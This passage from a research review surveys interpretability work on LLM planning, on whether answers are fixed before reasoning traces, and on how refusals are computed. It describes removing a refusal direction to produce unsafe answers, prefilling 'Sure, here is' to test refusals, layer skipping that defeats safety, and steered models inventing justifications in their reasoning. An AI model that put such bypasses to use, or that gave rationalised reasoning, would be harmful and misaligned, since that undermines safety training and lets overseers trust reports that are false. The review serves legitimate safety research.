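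Zhong and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model in which an extra layer turns a prediction of the next node into a prediction of the one after it. In training, this extra layer learns which nodes connect. Suppose it has learned that B connects to C, and a training path to some goal passes through C. If the model gives C too low a probability as the node after next, training raises B's score as a stop on the way to that goal. The model can therefore learn that B leads to the goal even if no training path to the goal went through B. The same update can also teach the model a false connection from its current node to B, but in experiments they found that the benefit outweighed this harm.

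*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives on several tasks. In every case, the trained model wrote its answer one token at a time.

| Task | Next-token | Two-token | Seven-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finding with two routes of five nodes | 50% | 100% | – |
| Countdown: combine numbers to reach a target | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
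| 3-SAT: find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

In the path-finding task, predicting one extra node was enough, even though the goal was further away. To test whether multi-token prediction helps only by blocking the Clever Hans cheat, Huang and colleagues built graphs that branch at every step, so that the previous node no longer determines the next. On these graphs, next-token training improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so blocking the cheat can't be its only advantage.

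Huang and colleagues also proved that multi-token prediction leads a simplified two-layer model to the backward solution, in which the first layer learns to attend to the goal and the second finds the node before it. The extra head gives the first layer a separate training signal, whereas next-token training entangles the signals for the two layers. The proof covers only three-node paths in this simplified model, but they found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer model on larger graphs.

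Multi-token prediction makes the backward solution easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will find it. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two versions of multi-token prediction with four heads failed on graphs with five routes of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token objectives made models significantly worse at predicting the next token, and suggests that such models may encode only information useful over a short distance.

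### Do the hidden states look further ahead?

A model could be more accurate because it plans further ahead or because it finds a better solution within the same planning horizon. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues examined this by applying their mutual-information measure to small models with the same architecture but different training objectives. Each path-finding graph contained two correct routes and one false one. They measured how much information the hidden states on the prompt carried about the correct route the model did not write, and divided this by the same measure for the false route.

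| Task | Objective | Accuracy | Information about the unused correct route, relative to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of four nodes | Next-token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Paths of four nodes | Multi-token | 88% | 6.29 |
| Paths of six nodes | Next-token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Paths of six nodes | Multi-token | 85% | 1.82 |

On the short paths, next-token training did at least as well as multi-token prediction, so it does not always prevent a model from learning to look ahead. On the long paths, multi-token prediction was far more accurate. If all three routes leave from the start, choosing one at random would succeed about two thirds of the time, so the next-token model may have done little planning to reach 60%.

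The horizon changed much less than the accuracy. On the long paths, the information in the multi-token model's hidden states was spread slightly more evenly across the different steps. On the artificial grammar, information about later tokens faded slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first describe this as a modest reduction in myopic behaviour, but conclude that there were no consistent differences between the objectives. Their method compresses the hidden states heavily, so it could miss a change that matters for the task. Still, these results give little reason to think multi-token prediction greatly extends a model's horizon in general.

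### Looking ahead before writing a token

Multi-token prediction usually changes only how a model is trained. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) also change how it generates text. At selected positions, their model feeds its final hidden state back in as an extra input, several times in a row. They train the first extra state to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after it, and so on. The extra states can all attend to each other, so a prediction of a later token can revise the prediction of the next one. The model then writes only the next token.

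This method, called latent lookahead, was tested on two-layer models trained from scratch. A control model received the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens, which allow extra processing without requiring a forecast.

| Task | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (which of two nodes can be reached) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
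| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra processing alone does not explain the gains on Sudoku. A next-token model with 32 layers reached only 80% on the small puzzles, and removing the reward for the intermediate forecasts reduced accuracy. Ordinary multi-token prediction helped, but its benefit levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew. The improvement on mazes is less certain because it amounts to roughly six more solved out of about 200 tested.

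The method helped much less with models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from 38.0% to at most 39.0% on school mathematics problems, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 46.3% to at most 47.0%. Qwen2.5 did not improve on Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly. Their results fit equally well with the possibility that short fine-tuning is not enough to teach a pretrained model a new way of computing its answers.

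This design lets researchers see what a model expects to write without training a probe. Training ties each extra state to a particular later token, so researchers can convert the state into token probabilities. In one Sudoku example, the model's first guess became steadily more confident as it computed further states. These forecasts can still be wrong, and the model may encode other expectations elsewhere.

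### Large models and refusals

Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models, partly for speed. The extra heads draft several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Gloeckle and colleagues generated code three times as fast this way, with the main model accepting an average of 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens. Recent work such as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) still aims partly to improve the drafts, and reports accepted drafts about 2% longer.

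DeepSeek-V3 is a well-known example of a model trained with multi-token prediction. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on another large model, gives better modelling and faster generation as reasons for using it. According to *AngelSpec* (2026), a growing number of production model families have adopted the method. One of them, Hy3, originally had only one extra prediction layer, trained to predict the token after the next one. That distance is far too short to directly reward forecasting a whole answer, though training on short distances might still teach a model skills that help over longer ones.

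None of this work measures refusals or how far into a response safety training reaches. In the closest comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse using three methods: training on example replies, on examples with written reasoning, and on preferences between replies. The method affected how the models computed refusals, independently of the data. The paper did not test multi-token prediction or latent lookahead.

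To measure the effect, researchers would need to train two models on the same data, one with each objective, and then give both the same safety training. They could force both models to begin a harmful reply with "Sure, here is" and count how often each still refused. They would also need to compare different stages of training, because the gradient of safety training could limit that training's reach even in a model that had learned to look ahead during pretraining.

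## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace lets a model work through problems it couldn't solve in one step, but it could also be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. When a model can answer a question directly, probes can often predict its answer before the trace begins. When the answer takes several steps, probes tend to do little better than guessing until those steps are nearly complete. Steering can change many of the answers that probes predict early, but this doesn't establish that the model had settled on them before it started reasoning.

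### Choosing a tool before thinking

A tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that looks up the weather. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models decide, before they start reasoning, to use a tool. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. For some requests a suitable tool was available, and for others the model had to respond without one.

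Linear probes trained on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning trace and was close to 1 by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe's prediction before the trace agreed with its prediction at the end. In the other cases, fewer than 20%, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

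Some of the probe's success may again come from the prompt alone. The BFCL test combines a dataset of requests that no tool fits with one of simple requests that a tool can handle, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the tool matches the request. Recognizing a match is a large part of deciding to call the tool, but a model could recognize one before it has decided.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then calculated the average difference between hidden states that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, and used it to steer the models. In their summary, steering flipped 7–79% of decisions. The table shows the rates at the strongest steering they tried, each measured on 100 held-out requests.

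| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with an unrelated direction from a true-or-false task never flipped a decision, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

The reasoning traces often changed to suit the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3 to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally responded that it couldn't play music. Under steering, its reasoning was that the user must want the volume control, and it set the volume to 100. Two language models judged the 62 tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3 on When2Call. They agreed on a label for 58 and classified 53 of those as relying on invented facts, values or user intentions.

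Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalisation, but they kept steering while the model wrote the trace, so the invented reasons may have helped to change the decision. Qwen3 was also harder to steer with its reasoning switched off, with the share of induced tool calls on When2Call falling from 62% to 29%. If steering only overwrote a decision made before the trace, reasoning shouldn't make the model easier to steer.

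### Yes-or-no answers before a rationale

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar experiments on five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning when asked but haven't had the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model. Each task was a question with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The probes used the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything.

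The table averages the results over the five models, calculated from the figures that Cox and colleagues give for each.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether an action is acceptable | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether a sports sentence is plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.748 |

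The probes were almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped, and weakest on logical deduction, where it helped most. This suggests that the models work out more of the answer during the reasoning on tasks where they need it. The pattern isn't exact, because reasoning helped almost as much on the sports task and the probes still did well there.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed 52–78% of their answers on anachronisms, the task with some of the best probe scores. A probe can therefore decode an answer almost perfectly before the reasoning is written, even though different reasoning could still change it. In the terms used for resampling, the model leaned strongly toward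 an answer but had not committed to it.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering by the same amount along random directions. In one case, a model justified its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Cox and colleagues argue that cases like this show the model can still reason coherently. In another case, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected a statement saying so. They argue that cases like this show the answer changing independently of the written reasoning.

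Of the 200 steered responses the researchers rechecked, 108 had originally been labeled as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Only 47 were coherent arguments from false premises, like the one about Messi, and 40 resembled the one about limes. At least some of the flips could therefore come from damaged reasoning, although damage alone wouldn't explain why the probe's direction worked better than random ones.

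For GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, answers were much less decodable before the trace, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped a negligible share of its answers on every task, including anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on their traces because reinforcement learning has made those traces useful.

Steering often changed the tool choices of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are reasoning models like GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B has a different architecture, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different method. Its negligible flip rate may therefore reflect an unsuitable steering method rather than show that its choice is settled only during reasoning.

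### Answers that appear near the end

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in twelve tasks, some of which a model can hardly solve without writing out intermediate steps. In one of these, Parity, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. Their probe passed a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer.

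On Parity, the probe was at chance for almost the whole trace. With one digit left to check, it gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 in both models. After the last digit, this rose to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the smaller model. All the digits were in the prompt from the start, so a model able to count ahead could have represented the answer much earlier.

On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which mostly test knowledge, the answer became partly decodable near the start. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse gist, because the probe's early predictions were correct less often than the model's answers with reasoning switched off. That comparison might underestimate the model, because the probe uses one hidden state, while a model that answers directly can draw on the hidden states for the whole question.

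The probes could also predict the length of the reasoning on Parity, but a longer sequence takes longer to count, so the length of the reasoning can be predicted from the prompt alone. The predictions were unreliable on a task about paths in a graph, where prompt length is only weakly related to reasoning length. This supports the concern that other studies of response length may have measured features of the request.

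Xu and colleagues used the early gist to decide when Qwen3-32B should skip its reasoning. The model skipped it whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens, which happened on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions and no Parity questions. Its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a late decision in a task that doesn't look like a calculation. Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. A classifier that saw only the text predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.631. Probes on hidden states scored 0.64–0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning trace, statistically indistinguishable from the text-only result, and 0.976 at the end.

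The same method gave a very different result on a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to output the decision directly. Probes scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, so they could detect a decision at that position when the model had made one. But the two models differed in what they would write next as well as in whether they had decided, because the fine-tuned model was about to output its decision while the reasoning model still had a whole trace to write.

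Mendi and Bent based the result on 196 short, reconstructed conversations. They checked four positions, so the decision could have formed anywhere in the last quarter. In complete conversations, they found a modest signal that was present before the reasoning and that the text alone didn't explain. They don't claim that the flat result holds in every case.

### The final answer or the next name?

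A probe could seem to detect a model's decision when it is only predicting the next name the model will write, because in many traces that name is also the final answer. But reasoning often mentions answers that the model goes on to reject. For example, a model working out who owns a red box might write, "It can't be Nora's, because hers is blue, so it must be Omar's." Just before "Nora", the hidden state has to favour that name, even though the final answer will be "Omar".

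In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon used an artificial task, DecisionDepth, in which a model applies rules to choose among several candidates. To separate the candidate the model was about to name from its final answer, they took the hidden state just before it first named a wrong candidate, and kept only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer.

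In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer 22.1%. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had merely learned to exclude the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract these baselines, averaged over the puzzles, before comparing the probes:

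Gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Decoding accuracy was close to chance for the final answer but almost perfect for the next name. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% accuracy for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

The timing of the final answer fits this too. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before. To check that the probe could detect an answer earlier, the researchers added the answer's own vector to the hidden states at a tenth of full strength. Accuracy on the final answer rose from 22% to 32%. The probe would therefore have detected a signal of that strength and form, but the model could encode its answer in another way.

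This objection affects some of the evidence for late decisions. Mendi and Bent's highest scores come from positions where the model is about to write its decision, and the jump on Parity comes when the model has finished counting and is ready to conclude. These high scores and the jump may show only that an answer is imminent. The objection doesn't affect the low scores before them, which are the evidence that the answer wasn't decodable earlier. Words about to be written also can't fully explain the early results on anachronisms or tool choice, because those probes worked before the reasoning began.

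### When the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also report the opposite result in another setting. They had Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and looked at every position where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. This time, the probe could use all the hidden states up to that position. It beat its baseline by 23 percentage points when predicting the next option and by 63 points when predicting the final answer.

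The probe predicted the model's final answer well even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it wasn't just predicting the correct answer.

The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next option keeps changing and is therefore harder to predict. But the final answer was clearly decodable, unlike in DecisionDepth.

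Han and colleagues don't identify what reverses the order, because they changed the model, task, positions and probe together. They tried to separate two of these by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the new kind of probe. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next name didn't train reliably in either model, so half the comparison was missing. Han and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

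In an exploratory analysis, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU in at least one of the two layers tested. The same model had favoured the next name on DecisionDepth, so the order can reverse without a change of model. The reversal could still be due to the task, the positions, the probe or the use of the model's reasoning mode.

### What seems to determine the timing

How hard the question is for the model explains much of the pattern. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared MMLU with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU, probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before another model reading the trace could. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, probes could decode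 the answers of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 early in the trace, but they became accurate for a 1.5-billion-parameter version only in the second half.

Probe design also matters. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on a single token were near chance throughout, even on MMLU. Only probes that combined the hidden states of many tokens worked. Researchers using only single-token probes would have concluded that the models hadn't settled on an answer.

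Yet Cox and colleagues got nearly perfect scores from single tokens, possibly because of what their probes predicted. "This sentence contains an anachronism" means much the same for every question, so one direction in the hidden states can represent it, whereas the meaning of "option B" changes with each question. A model might recognise the right answer to an MMLU question early without yet representing it as a letter. The anachronism task also consists entirely of recognising the anachronism, so the model has little left to work out after that.

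An answer can also settle after the reasoning begins but well before it ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. They kept only questions that the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. Gemma-4-26B reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens on average, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. In much of the remaining text, the models rechecked the answer without changing it.

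This helps reconcile the early and late results. On Parity, the answer appears when the counting finishes, which is also near the end of the trace. A model that kept rechecking its answer would reach it at the same stage of the calculation, but much earlier as a share of the trace. The percentage of the trace completed is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains. Scalena and colleagues also measure the answer a model gives when interrupted, which may differ from the one it would reach if left to continue.

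Their next test suggests that the answer depends on the earlier reasoning. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the jump, GPT-OSS-20B gave the same answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered the first part they also deleted the rest of the trace, which left the model no correct reasoning to fall back on.

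Mendi and Bent tried to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any reasoning. Cutting the trace short changed many decisions, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with the full trace. The content therefore had a modest effect. Deleting the reasoning would have made this effect look larger than it is, because Qwen3-8B speaks up almost every time when it doesn't reason.

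Reasoning can even produce the right answer when the model goes on to give a wrong one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used activation patching on reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. In all but six of these examples, copying a hidden state from at least one layer and position led to the correct answer. But trying so many layers and positions makes lucky successes more likely.

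Tool choices and judgements about anachronisms resemble questions a model can settle from the prompt alone, whereas a model needs the reasoning trace to solve Parity. Refusals could belong to either group.

### What steering a decision shows

Where steering worked, it showed that a specific direction in the hidden states can influence a tool choice or an answer, but not that the models used that direction to decide before they reasoned.

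The main difficulty is where the researchers steered the model. Cox and colleagues took their direction from the end of the prompt but added it only at later positions, including those where the model wrote its answer, so they never changed the hidden state in which the probe had found the answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may have come from making "yes" or "no" more likely just as the model answered. Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer on the prompt, but they continued throughout the response, so their results don't separate an early decision from the influence of later steering either.

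Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the model's hidden states to predict, from the first step of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for predictions from the text of that step. Steering against the probe's direction barely improved accuracy. When they mixed the model's hidden states equally with those from correct solutions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. But an intervention that wrecks the model's output can't show whether the model normally uses the signal.

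An intervention can also change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. In DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. They describe this test as exploratory, and the change in the name isn't surprising, because the state just before a name must contain what the model needs to write it. Still, a researcher who measured only the next name would have wrongly concluded that the intervention had changed the model's decision.

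A better test of early decisions would change the hidden states only at the end of the prompt. If the answer still flipped, something in those states must have influenced it. The researcher could then repeat the intervention while forcing the model to keep its original reasoning word for word. If the answer flipped again, the flip couldn't have come from a change in the written reasoning. If it flipped only when the model was free to write new reasoning, that would suggest the intervention had affected the answer through the reasoning.

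## Does a refusal rest on the request, the opening words or the expected answer?

Chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Most of the evidence fits an account in which the model detects harm in the request and later layers turn this into the opening words of a refusal. Refusals depend on the consequences of answering as well as on how alarming the request sounds, but no published study appears to have tested whether this dependence comes from models forecasting their answers.

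### Three accounts and what they predict

Suppose a model declines to explain how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. It may have classified the request as a type it learned to refuse, such as break-ins. Or safety training may mainly have made "I'm sorry" a likely opening after certain requests, with the rest of the refusal following from those words. Or the model may predict what the finished answer would contain or cause, and decline because a thief could use it.

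These accounts overlap, because something in the request has to trigger the opening words, and any forecast of the answer also starts from the request. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes one of these and holds the others fixed.

| What changes | If the request decides | If the opening words decide | If a forecast decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request, but not what the answer would contain | Refusal may change | Refusal may change | Little change |
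| First words of the reply | Little change | Refusal changes | Little change |
| The model's representation of its planned answer | Little change | Little change | Refusal changes |

Ordinary harmful prompts can't show whether a refusal rests on the request, the opening words or the expected answer. A request for malware sounds dangerous, usually gets a reply that opens with a stock apology, and would lead to a dangerous answer if the model complied, so all three accounts predict a refusal. All three also predict that the model will answer a request for a soup recipe. Many experiments compare only these two kinds of prompt, so a probe trained on them could be detecting an alarming topic, an upcoming apology or the content of a planned answer.

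A probe can score well using only the topic of the request. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a linear readout of the last prompt token distinguished ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937. It already scored 0.903 at the first layer, before the model had done most of its processing.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

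r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

They calculated this at every layer and at each of the template tokens, which separate the user's request from the reply. They then kept the one vector that was best at both preventing and causing refusals on a validation set.

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the researchers removed this direction from the hidden states, refusals dropped and unsafe answers became common. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

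The direction therefore controls refusal, but this doesn't show what normally activates it. The researchers selected it for its effect on refusals, and they intervened at every token, including those of the reply. In the yoga example, the model may have produced a false danger as a justification for a refusal that the steering forced, or the steering may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous. The researchers derived the direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so it could mix a signal for harm with a signal for refusing.

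### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying models' mistakes. They collected harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, then checked whether the hidden states for these mistakes resembled those for harmful instructions it had refused or harmless ones it had answered.

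At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions were similar whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, the hidden states grouped by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful instruction that it answered had a hidden state similar to that of a harmless one.

They took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Steering along either made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions differed. They therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction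 generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction can't simply promote words of refusal, because here it produced a word of agreement.

The effect may not hold for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% of replies flipped at first, but none did in a stricter version that matched the steering vector's size to that of a random control.

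The separation is also consistent with two of the three accounts. The harmfulness direction might represent the kind of request or what an answer would lead to, because whether a prompt could cause harm depends partly on the consequences of answering it.

### Recognising harm early, refusing late

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced the two signals through the layers of 18 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and its chat version. To measure how far a hidden state favours refusing, they passed it through the model's output layer and compared tokens typical of refusals with tokens typical of compliance:

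S = log(P(refusal tokens) / P(compliance tokens))

If the refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.6 and the compliance tokens 0.2, the score S is log 3, or about 1.1. A component's contribution to refusing is measured by how much S changes when the component adds its output to the hidden state.

Probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better using attention outputs than MLP outputs, especially in early layers. The MLPs contributed more than attention to refusing harmful prompts, mostly in late layers. The training that turns a base model into a chat model, including safety training, did not consistently make harm easier to decode, but it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. The median share of that contribution coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

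Refusal appears late partly because of how it was measured. Hidden states resemble the model's output mainly in the last layers, so a score based on output tokens will tend to find refusal there. But this can't explain why the contribution grew with training, because Weng and colleagues used the same score before and after. They had measured the base and chat models on differently formatted prompts, but the increase persisted in all six pairs they retested with identical input, although the exact layers varied more.

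The score counts tokens that begin a refusal, so the results also fit the view that a refusal depends on its opening words. The model learns to recognise harm in pretraining, and later training mostly connects that ability to a way of starting the reply.

*HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found an even clearer separation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. The change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical).

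The harm signal still influenced whether Sarvam-30B refused. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding it in a single forward pass raised the probability of refusal tokens for a few layers, but the effect vanished before the output. They conclude that the model builds up a refusal as it writes. Sarvam-30B writes a reasoning trace before answering, so this may not apply to models that answer immediately. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that the trace affects whether reasoning models refuse.

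### Is the refusal signal about harm at all?

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of a real person. The other two are similar questions that the model should answer.

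The researchers calculated one direction for refusals from ignorance and another for refusals on safety grounds. At the layer where the two were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. A question about a fictional person's phone number isn't dangerous, so a large part of the signal must represent something like declining to answer, for whatever reason.

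Features specific to safety or to lack of knowledge became prominent in later layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and only then specifies why. If so, a forecast of harm could hardly trigger the refusal. But late layers mostly prepare the next words, so these features may help write an explanation for a distinction the model had already made. Their probe results support this reading. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly. This gap was present from the early layers, so the two kinds of refusal already differed there.

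Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what information affects the refusal signal. He took 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements and patched OLMo-3-7B's hidden states from one request into the other. He first copied a single direction associated with moral content, then 3, 8 and 16. As he copied more directions, the share of the full effect on the model's moral judgement that he could reproduce rose from 0.05 to 0.66. For the refusal signal, the share levelled off at about a quarter, no more than he got from copying a single direction for harm. OLMo-3 therefore seems to refuse based on a narrow harm signal and to leave much of what it represents about right and wrong unused.

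The evidence for this difference is still weak. The confidence interval for one direct comparison of judgement and refusal includes zero, and the experiment measured the refusal signal in the hidden states rather than actual refusals. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgement (0.85 and 0.79). Reliance on a narrow harm signal would fit a simple classifier of requests, but the use of broad moral content could reflect either a more careful classifier or a forecast of the answer.

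### Marked as dangerous and answered anyway

To save computation, some models skip layers for tokens that seem to need less processing. Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that skipping layers can make a model less safe. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 8.33% of the harmful requests in one set, while FlexiDepth, a version of it that skips some later layers, did so for 41.67%.

A probe was trained at each layer to recognise harmful prompts from the last input token. The layer 16 probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on prompts it had not seen. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 led to a harmful answer even though the layer 20 probe classified them as harmful.

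This shows that recognising a harmful request isn't enough to produce a refusal. But 62 in 200 is not a typical failure rate, because it apparently comes from a layer-skipping model, which fails more often than ordinary Llama. Li and Harris don't report how many of the other 138 prompts the probe marked as dangerous, so we can't calculate how often recognition led to refusal.

They then had the model process each prompt with and without a single later layer. The model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it used layer 21, but wrote one when it skipped that layer. The probe at layer 16 had strongly marked the request as dangerous, and skipping a later layer can't change that reading. Across their tests, skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring one turned a harmful answer into a refusal. In 170 other cases, the model refused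 either way. A model can evidently fail to turn a danger signal into a refusal even when the signal is intact, although skipping one layer usually doesn't prevent the refusal.

### What the opening words contribute

The main evidence that refusals rest on the opening words is that safety training's effects are concentrated in the first few tokens, which is called shallow alignment. Many refusals are also uniform, which fits this account. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and explain their refusals.

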